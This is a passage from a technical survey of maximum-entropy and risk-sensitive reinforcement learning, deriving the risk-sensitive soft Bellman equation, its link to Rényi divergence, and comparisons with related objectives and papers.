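The entropy bonus can change which action is best even if the learning algorithm works perfectly. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which the first action leads to either a good state or a bad one. In the good state, actions in the middle tenth of the range cost −1 and all others cost 20. In the bad state, every action costs 1. The best policy goes to the good state and chooses from the middle tenth, which costs 2 less than going to the bad state. But restricting actions to that tenth lowers the entropy by log 10, or 2.30, so at α = 1 the maximum-entropy optimum goes to the bad state about 58 per cent of the time. Soft actor-critic learned actions leading to the bad state, and PPO learned actions leading to the good one.

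The same paper proves that adding suitable states to any decision problem can turn the maximum-entropy policy at a chosen state into any distribution, without affecting the true optimal policy. The proof does not establish how often this happens. In a simulated quadrotor task, soft actor-critic learned well with simplified dynamics but always failed with more realistic ones, while PPO succeeded. Zhang, Chang and Gao attribute such failures to the need for precise actions at critical moments, but do not conclude that the method is unsuitable for control in general.

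The entropy bonus also causes trouble when the policy can affect how long an episode lasts. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, train an agent to reach the end of a short chain, with a cost of 0.05 per step until it arrives. At α = 0.2, acting at random earns an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, so the agent does better by never finishing. In a simulated walking task, one robot did the splits and stayed in place, which prolonged the episode and collected more entropy. With continuous actions, the entropy can also be negative, which gives the agent a reason to end the episode early.

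Yu and colleagues recommend leaving the entropy term out of the critic's target and keeping it in the actor's update. This version did about as well as standard soft actor-critic, or better, across a range of control tasks. Because it no longer solves the soft Bellman equation, these results suggest that much of the practical benefit comes from keeping the policy random during training rather than from the maximum-entropy objective itself.

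### Origins and present use

The equation predates its use in machine learning. According to Pitis, John Rust derived it in econometrics in 1987 from a model in which people choose the option with the highest value, which depends partly on random influences the analyst cannot see. If those influences have a Gumbel distribution, the choices follow Boltzmann probabilities. Shen traces the entropy bonus in reinforcement learning to work by Williams and Peng in 1991.

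In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum entropy to inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring people's goals from their behaviour. Ziebart's 2010 thesis developed the principle of maximum causal entropy, in which each action can depend only on what the decision-maker has observed so far. Kappen and Todorov developed related methods in the 2000s. Soft Q-learning extended the approach to neural networks and continuous actions in 2017. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first version of the soft actor-critic algorithm.

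Researchers still build on soft actor-critic. *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) keeps the algorithm's objective but replaces the usual Gaussian distribution over actions with a more flexible generative model, and *Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation* (2026) also uses soft policy iteration. Soft actor-critic is less dominant in practical robotics, where Zhang, Chang and Gao report that most recent work combines imitation with methods such as PPO.

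For language models, *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) names PPO and GRPO as the main algorithms. A newer approach trains directly on the formula for the optimal policy, which in cost notation is α log(π*(u|x)/π_ref(u|x)) = V(x) − Q(x, u). In *Advantage Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) penalise the squared difference between the two sides, with V and Q estimated for the current policy, and prove that the sides agree everywhere only at the optimum. They report better results than existing methods on mathematics and coding tasks.

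### Reasons for using it

Exploration is the most common reason for adding entropy to the objective. A random policy keeps trying different actions, and a Boltzmann policy concentrates its trials on those that look promising. Haarnoja and colleagues report in their 2018 papers that this speeds up learning. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, object that ordinary reinforcement learning can also use random policies. They add that many papers train a random policy and then evaluate a deterministic one, as the soft actor-critic experiments do by taking the policy's mean action. If randomness only helps the agent learn, it does not have to be part of the final objective.

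A second reason is that people do not always choose the best option. A Boltzmann policy takes better actions more often without ruling out the rest, so it can explain occasional mistakes. Eysenbach and Levine connect this policy to probability matching, in which people or animals choose options in proportion to their payoffs. In one comparison they cite, Yale students nearly always matched probabilities, while rats almost always chose the better option. The connection depends on how one defines the cost, because Boltzmann probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a payoff, not the payoff itself. As Pitis notes, one can infer only the ratio Q/α from behaviour, so someone who cares little about the outcome looks the same as someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly.

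Pitis also offers a justification from first principles. Expected utility theory requires the value of a lottery to equal the average value of its outcomes, but the soft value of 2.687 in the example is below the policy's average cost of 3.269. Pitis applies this requirement only to chance events in the environment and uses different axioms for the agent's own choices. Under one axiom, the relative probability of two actions depends only on the difference d between their Q values, through some function ψ(d). With at least three actions, consistency then requires ψ(d_1)ψ(d_2) = ψ(d_1 + d_2), so ψ must be an exponential. Another axiom ties an action's probability to the loss in value from removing it, which yields the soft Bellman equation. The entropy term then represents the value of being able to choose. These axioms are doubtful for the near-duplicate responses, since adding paraphrases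 should not make a distinct response less likely.

The remaining reason is robustness, since an agent that has learned several ways to do a task may cope better when conditions change. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, find that policies trained with an entropy bonus are more robust to noisy observations of chaotic systems. (Their printed objective adds the entropy to a cost to be minimised, but should subtract it.) This robustness differs from the protection a risk-averse controller has, because the soft Bellman equation does not penalise variability in the cost.

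## One equation that is both risk-sensitive and soft

The risk-sensitive Bellman equation has a log-average-exponential over next states and an ordinary minimum over actions. The soft Bellman equation has an ordinary average over next states and a log-sum-exponential over actions. Each changes the line of the ordinary Bellman equation that the other leaves alone, so one can make both changes at once. That gives the risk-sensitive soft Bellman equation:

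Q_t(x, u) = c_t(x, u) + (1/η) log Σ_{x′} p(x′|x, u) exp(ηV_{t+1}(x′)),

V_t(x) = −α log Σ_u exp(−Q_t(x, u)/α).

When η is positive, the two exponents have opposite signs, so the equation acts as if an adversary made high-cost next states more likely while a helper made low-cost actions more likely.

Recursions of this kind are not new. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, used one for an agent that has limited capacity to deliberate and does not fully trust its model. It has one parameter for actions and another for the agent's beliefs about the transition probabilities, and they proved that repeated updates converge when costs are discounted. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, put one parameter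 on actions and another on next states. By sending these to zero or infinity, they recover the ordinary, robust, risk-sensitive and soft equations. (They maximise rewards, so their two parameters are 1/α and −η in the notation used here.)

The recursion alone does not show what the controller minimises over the whole run. If both lines had the same exponential parameter, averaging in stages would combine them into one certainty equivalent of the total cost, but they do not combine because one line has η and the other has −1/α. Bhole and colleagues derive the equation from an objective with separate KL penalties on the policy and the transitions. Ito and Kashima derive it from an objective with no second player, the exponential criterion with one extra term in the exponent.

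### The objective

The extra term is α log π(u|x), added to the cost of every step. The controller chooses its policy to minimise

(1/η) log E[exp(η(C + α log π(u_0|x_0) + … + α log π(u_{T−1}|x_{T−1})))].

This is log-probability regularisation. With finitely many actions, log π(u|x) is never positive, so the term lowers the cost, and lowers it more for rarer actions. At α = 1, the reduction is 0.69 for an action that the policy takes half the time and 4.61 for one that it takes once in a hundred times.

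As η goes to zero, the criterion becomes the plain average, and the objective becomes that of maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) reinforcement learning. For small η, the objective is roughly the mean of the sum of C and the log-probability terms, plus η/2 times the variance of that sum. The objective therefore penalizes variation in this sum, which may be quite different from variation in the cost alone.

### Solving one step

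Suppose the controller knows Q(x, u) for every action in state x. It has to choose probabilities π(u) that minimise

(1/η) log Σ_u π(u) exp(η(Q(x, u) + α log π(u))).

Let Z = Σ_u exp(−Q(x, u)/α) again, and let π*(u) = exp(−Q(x, u)/α)/Z be the Boltzmann policy. Then Q(x, u) = −α log π*(u) − α log Z, and so

Q(x, u) + α log π(u) = −α log Z + α log(π(u)/π*(u)).

The term −α log Z is the same for every action. By the shift property it comes out of the criterion unchanged, which leaves

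−α log Z + (1/η) log Σ_u π(u) (π(u)/π*(u))^{ηα}.

The sum is the one in a Rényi divergence. For a positive order β other than one, the Rényi divergence of π from π* is

D_β(π‖π*) = (1/(β − 1)) log Σ_u π(u)^β π*(u)^{1−β},

and its limit as β goes to one is the KL divergence. Setting β = 1 + ηα turns the one-step objective into

−α log Z + α D_{1+ηα}(π‖π*).

At η = 0, this is the earlier formula for the MaxEnt problem, with its KL divergence. A nonzero η changes the order of the divergence. It also changes the Q values, and therefore the policy π* from which the divergence is measured.

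Raising the order gives more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under the first distribution than under the second. Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026) illustrate this in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* with two normal distributions that have variance 1 and means 2 apart. The divergence is 1 at order 0.5, 2 at order 1 and 4 at order 2. Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, a general property listed in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012).

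### Why ηα has to exceed −1

The Boltzmann policy is the only optimal policy if the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences* (2020) states that this property, which has a short proof, holds for every positive order.

Let r(u) = π(u)/π*(u). The average of r under π* is one because the probabilities π(u) add up to one. The sum inside the logarithm is the average of r^{1+ηα} under π*. If ηα is positive, this power is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average is at least one, and both the logarithm and the divergence are at least zero. If ηα is between −1 and 0, the power is concave, so the average is at most one and the logarithm is at most zero. The formula divides the logarithm by a negative number, so the divergence is again at least zero. In both cases, the divergence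 is zero only if r is constant, which means π = π*.

Below −1, the exponent 1 + ηα is negative and the power is convex again, while the division is still by a negative number. The divergence is then never positive, and the Boltzmann policy becomes the *worst* choice. There is no best one. At α = 1 and η = −2, the objective is

−(1/2) log Σ_u exp(−2Q(x, u))/π(u),

and the controller can push it down without limit by making the probability of some action smaller and smaller without ever reaching zero. The rebate for that action grows as the action becomes rarer, and a controller this risk-seeking judges a policy by its jackpot, however seldom the jackpot comes up. At exactly ηα = −1, every policy that gives each action some probability has the same value.

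This lower limit comes from the log-probability term. Without it, the exponential criterion makes sense for any negative η when costs are bounded.

### From one step to the whole run

The backward calculation works as it did without regularisation. Given x and u, the new term contributes a fixed factor π(u|x)^{ηα} to the exponential of the total, and this factor passes through the average over next states. A lower value in any next state still lowers the criterion, so the controller does best to act optimally from the next step on. Each earlier step is then a copy of the one-step problem, with V_t(x) = −α log Z and the optimal policy

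π_t(u|x) = exp((V_t(x) − Q_t(x, u))/α).

Ito and Kashima prove this for α = 1 in their main text and for every positive temperature α in an appendix, with the condition η > −1/α. For continuous actions, the sum in Z becomes an integral, which the theorem requires to be finite. Bounded costs and a bounded set of actions guarantee this.

A risk-sensitive controller has a Boltzmann policy over Q values if the log-probability term is inside the exponential in its objective. The Q values must come from the combined recursion, because they include the log-probability terms from later steps. Putting an ordinary risk-sensitive controller's Q values into a Boltzmann formula gives the right policy at the last step but generally not at earlier ones.

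In the running example, the final choice is between a sure cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3. At η = 0.1 and α = 1, the gamble has Q = 4.157, so

V = −log(exp(−4) + exp(−4.157)) = 3.382.

If the controller first incurs a cost of 1 and then faces this choice with probability one half, the value at the start is 1 + 10 log(0.5 exp(0.3382) + 0.5) = 2.83. It was 3.20 for the risk-sensitive controller without regularisation and 2.34 for the MaxEnt controller.

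### Special cases

The equations of the earlier sections are limits of the combined one. The last column gives the chance of gambling in the running example.

| Setting | Over next states | Over actions | Equation | Chance of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.1, α = 1 | log-average-exponential | log-sum-exponential | risk-sensitive soft | 0.461 |
| η = 0.1, α → 0 | log-average-exponential | minimum | risk-sensitive | 0 |
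| η → 0, α = 1 | average | log-sum-exponential | soft (MaxEnt) | 0.731 |
| η → 0, α → 0 | average | minimum | ordinary | 1 |
| ηα → −1, α = 1 | log-average-exponential with η = −1/α | log-sum-exponential | control as inference | 0.975 |

The name in the last row refers to treating the choice of actions as a probability calculation conditioned on the trajectory being "optimal".

In the fourth row, the order of the two limits matters only for ties. Suppose the gamble cost exactly 4 on average. If the temperature goes to zero first, a risk-averse controller always plays safe, and keeps doing so as η falls to zero. If η goes to zero first, the two actions have equal Q values, and the policy chooses each half the time at every temperature.

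Rosas and colleagues also include the limit of extreme caution, in which the exponential over next states picks out the worst next state the model allows. Even in this limit, the policy over actions remains random if α stays positive.

### How temperature and risk aversion interact

The probability of gambling depends on the difference between the two Q values, divided by α:

| η | α → 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
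|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.870 | 0.594 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.550 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.348 | 0.461 | 0.492 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.000000005 | 0.008 | 0.277 |

The risk parameter determines which action is more likely, and the temperature determines how much more likely it is. Raising the temperature moves the probabilities in every row towards one half, so the risk-neutral controller chooses the safe action more often, while the cautious ones gamble more often. Adding randomness to a risk-averse controller, perhaps to help it learn, therefore makes it somewhat less cautious.

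The policy gives every action a positive probability, whatever the value of η. As η goes to infinity, the Q value of the gamble rises toward 10, its maximum cost, so at α = 1 the policy still gambles about once in 400 times. An ordinary risk-sensitive controller, by contrast, stops gambling completely once η passes 0.087.

The objective also measures how much a wrong policy loses. At η = 0.1 and α = 1, the optimum is 3.382. The MaxEnt policy, which gambles with probability 0.731, scores 3.546. The gap of 0.163 is the Rényi divergence of order 1.1 of the MaxEnt policy from the optimal policy. Tossing a fair coin is nearly optimal, at 3.386. Always playing safe scores 4 because a deterministic policy earns no rebate.

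### Deterministic dynamics

Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

Q_t(x, u) + α log π_t(u|x) = V_t(x).

The right-hand side does not depend on the action. In the example, at η = 0.1 and α = 1, the safe action gives 4 + log 0.539 = 3.382, and the gamble gives 4.157 + log 0.461 = 3.382. An action with a higher Q value is less probable, so its log-probability term subtracts more, by exactly the difference in Q. The total is the same whichever action the policy draws, so the policy's own randomness adds no risk.

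If the dynamics are deterministic, there is no other source of risk. The log-average-exponential over a single next state x′ is simply V_{t+1}(x′), so η disappears from the recursion, and what remains is the soft Bellman equation. The MaxEnt policy is therefore optimal for every η above −1/α. One can also see this along a single trajectory. Each step contributes

c_t(x_t, u_t) + α log π_t(u_t|x_t) = V_t(x_t) − V_{t+1}(x_{t+1}),

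and adding up the steps and the terminal cost cancels everything except V_0(x_0). Every trajectory has the same total, and the certainty equivalent of a constant is that constant, whatever η is.

Without regularisation, risk-sensitive and risk-neutral controllers were already known to agree when the dynamics are deterministic, since nothing is random. Ito and Kashima point out that the regularised result is less obvious, because the policy makes the states and costs random even though the dynamics are deterministic. They also mention earlier work by Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, which linked the two objectives by heuristically assuming that the cost is uniformly distributed, an assumption the theorem does not need.

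They take the result as a clue to why MaxEnt policies are robust, since the optimal randomness does not affect the policy's risk sensitivity. But it also means that η does not protect against the controller's own random choices. Suppose a robot with perfectly accurate motors walks beside a drop. A normal step costs 0, and a step over the edge costs 100. At α = 20, the optimal policy steps over the edge with probability 1/(1 + exp(5)), or about 0.7 per cent, for every admissible η. The entropy term subtracts almost exactly 100 from the cost of such a rare action, so the objective counts the fall as no worse than a normal step. To make the robot safer, one has to lower α or rule the action out.

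The same thing happens in the gamble. At η = 1 and α = 1, the policy gambles only 0.8 per cent of the time. Applying the exponential criterion with the same η to its actual cost, without the rebates, gives 4.68, compared with 4 for always playing safe. Never gambling is therefore better on cost alone.

### Log-probability is not entropy

When η = 0, adding α log π(u|x) to each step cost is equivalent to subtracting α times the policy's entropy in that state, because both change the expected cost by the same amount. They are not equivalent inside an exponential, because the log-probability varies with the sampled action while the entropy is fixed for each state. Ito and Kashima therefore no longer call the term an entropy bonus when η is nonzero.

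Suppose the controller used the ordinary (Shannon) entropy instead. The one-step problem would be to minimise

(1/η) log Σ_u π(u) exp(ηQ(x, u)) − αH(π).

In the running example, this gives nearly the same answer as before at η = 0.1 and α = 1, with a gambling probability of 0.461. At η = 1, the gambling probability is 0.008 in the log-probability version and about 10⁻⁵², effectively never, in the entropy version. In the entropy version, a bad draw from the policy counts as a risk like any other, because no bonus specific to that draw offsets it.

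The policy that solves this second problem is not a Boltzmann policy over Q. Setting the derivative to zero shows that π(u) is proportional to

exp(−exp(ηQ(x, u))/(ηαM)),

where M is the policy's own average of exp(ηQ). There is an exponential inside an exponential, and the policy appears on both sides of the equation. For someone who wants a simple recursion this is a drawback. For someone who wants a controller that avoids dangerous actions, the stronger aversion to bad draws may be the better property. Ito and Kashima argue that the log-probability term suits risk-sensitive learning better, partly because the theory in an earlier study with Shannon entropy holds only for almost risk-neutral controllers. They also show that a different measure, Rényi entropy, leads back to a Boltzmann policy.

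### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

In linear-quadratic control, regularisation leaves the average action unchanged. Take the earlier system x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, with step cost (xᵀQx + uᵀRu)/2 and Gaussian noise of covariance W. Suppose V_{t+1} is quadratic. Averaging exp(ηV_{t+1}) over the noise replaces the matrix P_{t+1} by P̃_{t+1}, as before, so the Q value is quadratic in the action. Up to terms that do not involve u, it is

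(u − K_t x)ᵀ(R + BᵀP̃_{t+1}B)(u − K_t x)/2,

where K_t x is the optimal action of the risk-sensitive controller without regularisation. The exponential of minus this expression, divided by α, is a normal density. The optimal policy is therefore normal, with mean K_t x and covariance α(R + BᵀP̃_{t+1}B)⁻¹.

The soft value is the log-sum-exponential with an integral in place of the sum. For a quadratic function, it equals the minimum plus a constant that does not depend on the state, so the matrix P_t is the same as without regularisation, and the argument repeats at the previous step. Ito and Kashima prove this for the whole horizon. As before, W⁻¹ − ηP_{t+1} must be positive definite at every step to avoid breakdown.

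For the one-step scalar example, with P = W = R = 1 and α = 1:

| η | Mean action divided by x | Variance of the action |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.400 | 0.600 |
| 0 | −0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | −0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | −0.909 | 0.091 |

In this example, the gains are the same as those of the unregularised controller. At a fixed temperature, the variance falls as η rises, because a more risk-averse controller has a more sharply curved Q, which makes a given departure from the best action more costly.

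Outside the linear-quadratic case, the policy's mean generally differs from the unregularised action. If Q rises steeply on one side of its minimum and gently on the other, the Boltzmann policy puts more probability on the gentle side, which shifts its mean that way. Future rebates can also change the Q values.

Lleo and Runggaldier (2025), in *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem*, treat a similar problem without a log-probability term. Their work comes from risk-sensitive investment, where model parameters are hard to estimate and some experimentation is useful. The action at each step is a mean chosen by the controller plus normal noise with a given covariance. They rewrite the exponential criterion as a game in which an adversary can shift both the system noise and the exploration noise, with a quadratic penalty for each shift.

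The scalar example shows the effect of the missing term. At η = 0.5, adding noise of variance S to the best action raises the exponential criterion by −log(1 − 1.5S), which is 0.69 for the table's variance of S = 1/3. At η = 0.1, with the same S and the same curvature of Q, the increase would be −5 log(1 − 0.3S), or 0.53.

At η = 0.5 the criterion becomes infinite once S reaches 2/3, so too much exploration also causes a breakdown. With the log-probability term, the objective stays finite at every temperature, even though the policy's variance is 2/3 at α = 2 and 1 at α = 3.

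### Matching a target distribution

Ito and Kashima arrived at their objective by a different route, which also explains why η matters only when the environment is random. Start with uniformly random actions, and reweight each trajectory in proportion to exp(−C/α). This tilted distribution over trajectories, p*, favours low costs. Now look for the policy whose own distribution over trajectories, p^π, is closest to p*. The transition probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel in their ratio, which leaves

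p^π/p* = constant × π(u_0|x_0) × … × π(u_{T−1}|x_{T−1}) × exp(C/α).

Putting this ratio into the Rényi divergence of order 1 + ηα gives the log-probability objective divided by α, plus a constant, so minimising one also minimises the other.

If the dynamics are deterministic, some policy matches p* exactly. The divergence is then zero at every positive order, so the same policy is best for every admissible η. With random dynamics, an exact match is usually impossible. In the running example at α = 1, p* assigns probability 0.0255 to the safe action, 0.9745 to the gamble's good outcome, and about 0.00002 to its bad outcome. No policy can match these probabilities, because the gamble has a 30% chance of the bad outcome whenever it is chosen. The smallest achievable divergence is 2.36 at order one and 3.05 at order 1.1.

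The order determines which imperfect match is best. A high order heavily penalises trajectories that are common under the policy but rare under the target, such as losing the gamble, so the controller gambles less. A low order penalises them only lightly, as long as the policy also covers the trajectories that are likely under the target. Kataoka and colleagues call the first tendency, which is risk-averse, "zero-forcing" and the second, which is risk-seeking, "mass-covering".

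Their paper proves a continuous-time counterpart for systems with random noise at every instant. The order of the divergence is 1 + λη, where λ corresponds to the temperature. However, the policy need not be random, and a quadratic cost on the control input replaces the log-probability term. The equivalence also needs stronger conditions. The control and the noise must act on the system through the same channels, and the weight on the control cost must match the noise level and the risk parameter.

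For a scalar system dx = u dt + σ dw with control cost Ru²/2, the matching condition is Rσ² = λ/(1 + λη). If R and σ are both 1, then λ and the order both equal 1/(1 − η). The order is 2 at η = 0.5 and grows without limit as η approaches 1. When η is 1 or more, no positive λ satisfies the condition, so for this control cost the equivalence covers only a limited range of risk aversion.

*Continuous-time Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Quadratic Variation Penalty* combines the exponential objective with entropy regularisation in continuous time. Over a very short time, the log-average-exponential of the next value is close to that value's mean plus η/2 times its variance. These small variances add up along the trajectory to the quadratic variation of the value, and the learning problem includes a penalty on this quantity, scaled by the risk parameter.

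## Other objectives that lead to the same kind of policy

Several objectives besides log-probability regularisation lead to a Boltzmann policy, proportional to exp(−Q(x, u)/α), so one cannot tell from the form of the policy alone what the controller is minimising. These objectives can still produce different behaviour, because the Q values at earlier steps depend on V, and the recursion for V can differ between objectives.

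### Rényi entropy

Ito and Kashima give a second construction, which replaces the log-probability term with an entropy that is fixed for each state. The controller minimises

(1/η) log E[exp(η(C − αH_β(π(·|x_0)) − … − αH_β(π(·|x_{T−1}))))], with β = 1 − ηα.

Here H_β is the Rényi entropy of order β,

H_β(π) = (1/(β(1 − β))) log Σ_u π(u)^β,

which becomes the ordinary (Shannon) entropy as β tends to 1. The objective therefore becomes the MaxEnt one as η goes to zero.

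The one-step problem is to minimise (1/η) log Σ_u π(u) exp(ηQ(x, u)) − αH_β(π). For ηα between 0 and 1, Hölder's inequality solves it. For positive numbers a(u) and b(u),

Σ_u a(u)^β b(u)^{1−β} ≤ (Σ_u a(u))^β (Σ_u b(u))^{1−β},

with equality only when a and b are proportional. Let a(u) = π(u) exp(ηQ(x, u)) and b(u) = exp(−βQ(x, u)/α). The exponentials cancel on the left, leaving Σ_u π(u)^β. Taking logarithms and dividing by ηβ shows that the objective is never below

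V(x) = −(α/(1 − ηα)) log Σ_u exp(−(1 − ηα)Q(x, u)/α).

It equals this bound when a is proportional to b, that is, when π(u) is proportional to exp(−Q(x, u)/α). Ito and Kashima prove the result for every η except 0 and 1/α, when costs are bounded below.

The Q line of the recursion is unchanged, but the V line has the extra coefficient 1 − ηα, or 1 − η when α = 1. The policy therefore has temperature α, while the value has temperature α/(1 − ηα).

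The earlier example with two routes shows the effect. One route leads to a state with a single action that costs 3, and the other to a state with ten actions that each cost 4. At α = 1:

| η | Temperature in V | Value of the ten-action state | Chance of going there |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.85 | 0.54 |
| towards 0 | 1 | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.61 | 0.97 |
| 2 | −1 | 6.30 | 0.035 |

This environment is deterministic, yet η changes the choice. With the log-probability term, the chance is 0.79 for every η above −1. The difference arises because a uniform choice among n actions has Rényi entropy (log n)/(1 − ηα), so a larger η increases the bonus. Once ηα exceeds 1, the order is negative and the bonus becomes a penalty for having many actions, which is hard to defend as a reason to act randomly.

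This depends partly on how Rényi entropy is defined. A more common definition divides by 1 − β alone, so a uniform choice has entropy log n at every order. If that entropy has a fixed weight α′, the values in this example no longer depend on η, but the policy's temperature becomes α′/(1 + ηα′), so a more risk-averse controller acts less randomly.

In linear-quadratic control, the two constructions give the same policy at every step as long as ηα is below 1, because their value functions differ only by a constant.

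### Why Shannon entropy does not fit

Inside the exponential criterion, the log-probability term becomes a power of π(u), and the Rényi entropy becomes a power of Σ_u π(u)^β. Both combine easily with exp(ηQ). Shannon entropy instead becomes

exp(−ηαH(π)) = Π_u π(u)^{ηαπ(u)},

where each probability appears in its own exponent. The best policy then has the double-exponential form found earlier.

Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, use the Shannon version with discounted rewards. They keep the Boltzmann update from soft actor-critic and prove that it improves the policy if η is close to zero and the discount factor is close to one. For small η, they can replace the average of an exponential with the exponential of an average, which removes the difficulty.

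The running example shows how this can fail. At α = 1, always playing safe scores 4 on the Shannon objective. At η = 0.1, switching to the Boltzmann policy lowers the score to 3.38, but at η = 1 it raises the score to 4.64, so in that case the update makes the policy worse. In their main experiments, Enders and colleagues set the entropy weight to zero partway through training. Keeping it positive in the risk-sensitive algorithm did not improve results further.

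### Separate penalties on actions and transitions

Bhole and colleagues let a second player choose imagined transition probabilities q in place of the true ones, p. For positive η, the problem is

min_π max_q E_{π,q}[C + α Σ_t D(π(·|x_t)‖π_ref(·|x_t)) − (1/η) Σ_t D(q(·|x_t, u_t)‖p(·|x_t, u_t))].

The controller incurs a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and the second player for departing from the true dynamics. The penalty weights, λ^P and λ^S, correspond to 1/α and −η respectively. For negative η, both players minimise.

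By the variational formula, the choice of q turns the average over next states into a log-average-exponential. The choice of π then gives

V_t(x) = −α log Σ_u π_ref(u|x) exp(−Q_t(x, u)/α).

With a uniform reference and the same number of actions in every state, this is the risk-sensitive soft Bellman equation with a constant added at each step. (The paper's main theorem has V_t where the recursion for Q_t should have V_{t+1}, but the proof has the correct index.) Rosas and colleagues give the corresponding formula for the recursive discounted criterion, where the discount factor δ multiplies the second player's penalty.

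This objective applies the exponential only to the environment's randomness and takes a plain average over the controller's actions. The loss from using a suboptimal policy at the last step is therefore α times an ordinary KL divergence from the Boltzmann policy. With log-probability regularisation, the loss is α times a Rényi divergence of order 1 + ηα. The next table compares the three objectives on the choice between the safe action and the gamble, at η = 0.1 and α = 1. The best policy under each objective gambles with probability 0.461.

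| Objective | Best value | Loss from gambling with probability 0.731 | Allowed η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 3.382 | 0.163 | above −1/α |
| Rényi entropy | 3.306 | 0.152 | any except 1/α |
| Two penalties, uniform reference | 4.076 | 0.150 | any |

If a controller cannot represent the Boltzmann policy exactly, for instance because its neural network produces only distributions of a simple shape, the objectives can lead to different approximations.

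### Returning to the unregularised optimum

The reference policy can change between iterations. Bhole and colleagues solve the two-penalty problem, use the solution as the next reference policy, and repeat. Their argument uses majorisation, minimising an upper bound that equals the true objective at the current policy.

Let F(π) be the value of the game for policy π without the policy penalty, and let G(π|π_k) be its value with the penalty and with π_k as reference. The penalty is never negative and is zero at π = π_k, so G is never below F and the two are equal at π_k. If π_{k+1} minimises G, then

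F(π_{k+1}) ≤ G(π_{k+1}|π_k) ≤ G(π_k|π_k) = F(π_k).

Each round therefore lowers F or leaves it unchanged. (The paper writes the update as a minimisation over both players' choices, which is right only for negative η. For positive η, G has to include the second player's maximisation.)

The paper equates F with the exponential criterion, but the equality is exact only for deterministic policies, because F averages over the controller's own random choices. Both have the same minimum, since each has an optimal deterministic policy.

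A guarantee that F never rises does not by itself show that the policies reach the optimum. Bhole and colleagues credit convergence to earlier work, by Rawlik and colleagues for the risk-neutral problem and by Lefebvre for the risk-seeking one. With finitely many states and actions and a fixed horizon, a direct argument covers every η. At the last step, each round multiplies the probability of action u by exp(−Q(x, u)/α) and rescales, so after k rounds

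π_k(u|x) ∝ π_0(u|x) exp(−kQ(x, u)/α).

This is the solution at temperature α/k, and as k grows it concentrates on the actions with the lowest Q. In the running example at η = 0.1 and α = 1, a controller that initially gambles with probability 0.5 does so with probability 0.461 after one round, 0.172 after ten and 0.009 after thirty. The value at the last step therefore approaches the ordinary minimum, and the same reasoning applies to the step before.

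The temperature α affects only how quickly the policy changes. At α = 0.1, three rounds have the same effect on the last choice as thirty at α = 1. The starting policy must give every action some probability, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied.

### Whole trajectories and a uniform reference

Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, apply the exponential criterion to the total reward of a trajectory. They use the variational formula to rewrite this objective as an optimisation over trajectory distributions, with a KL penalty for departing from the distribution the policy generates. In a remark, they replace that reference distribution with a uniform one and conclude that MaxEnt reinforcement learning is a special case of their objective.

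In cost terms, the remark takes η to be negative. If there are N possible trajectories, the problem becomes

min_q {E_q[C] − (1/|η|) H(q)} + (log N)/|η|.

This looks like the MaxEnt objective with α = 1/|η|. Noorani and colleagues call their assumptions heuristic. In the remark, the trajectories are uniform, whereas Ito and Kashima describe the cost as uniform.

The resemblance ends when the environment is random. In the original objective, the policy determines the reference distribution, so fixing the reference removes the policy from the problem and leaves only q to choose. q can be any distribution over trajectories, including one that changes the odds of the gamble. The entropy of q also includes randomness in the environment, while the MaxEnt objective includes only the randomness of the actions.

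The three trajectories in the running example are playing safe, winning the gamble and losing it. At α = 1, the best q gives them probabilities of 0.018, 0.982 and 0.00004. Again, no policy can produce this distribution, and the MaxEnt policy gambles with a probability of only 0.731.

A more realistic reference is the trajectory distribution of a controller that chooses actions by tossing a fair coin, with outcomes following the true odds. With this reference, choosing q freely gives a value of 1.02, while the MaxEnt controller, which cannot change the odds, gets 3.38. The gap of 2.36 is the smallest achievable KL divergence found in the previous section.

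The remark does hold for deterministic dynamics with a fixed starting state and the same number of actions in every state. The actions then determine the trajectory, so q amounts to a policy and all of q's entropy comes from the actions.

### Continuous time

Kataoka and colleagues prove the continuous-time equivalence between risk-sensitive control and Rényi-divergence minimisation by comparing distributions over trajectories. For the earlier scalar system dx = u dt + σ dw, let P be the distribution of trajectories under the control u, and P_0 the distribution with no control. The target P* reweights P_0 in proportion to exp(−S/λ), where S is the total state cost, excluding the cost of control. The aim is to find the u that minimises the Rényi divergence of order β = 1 + λη of P from P*.

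Girsanov's theorem, which compares the trajectory distributions of systems with different drifts, gives

log(dP/dP_0) = ∫(u/σ) dw + ½∫(u/σ)² dt.

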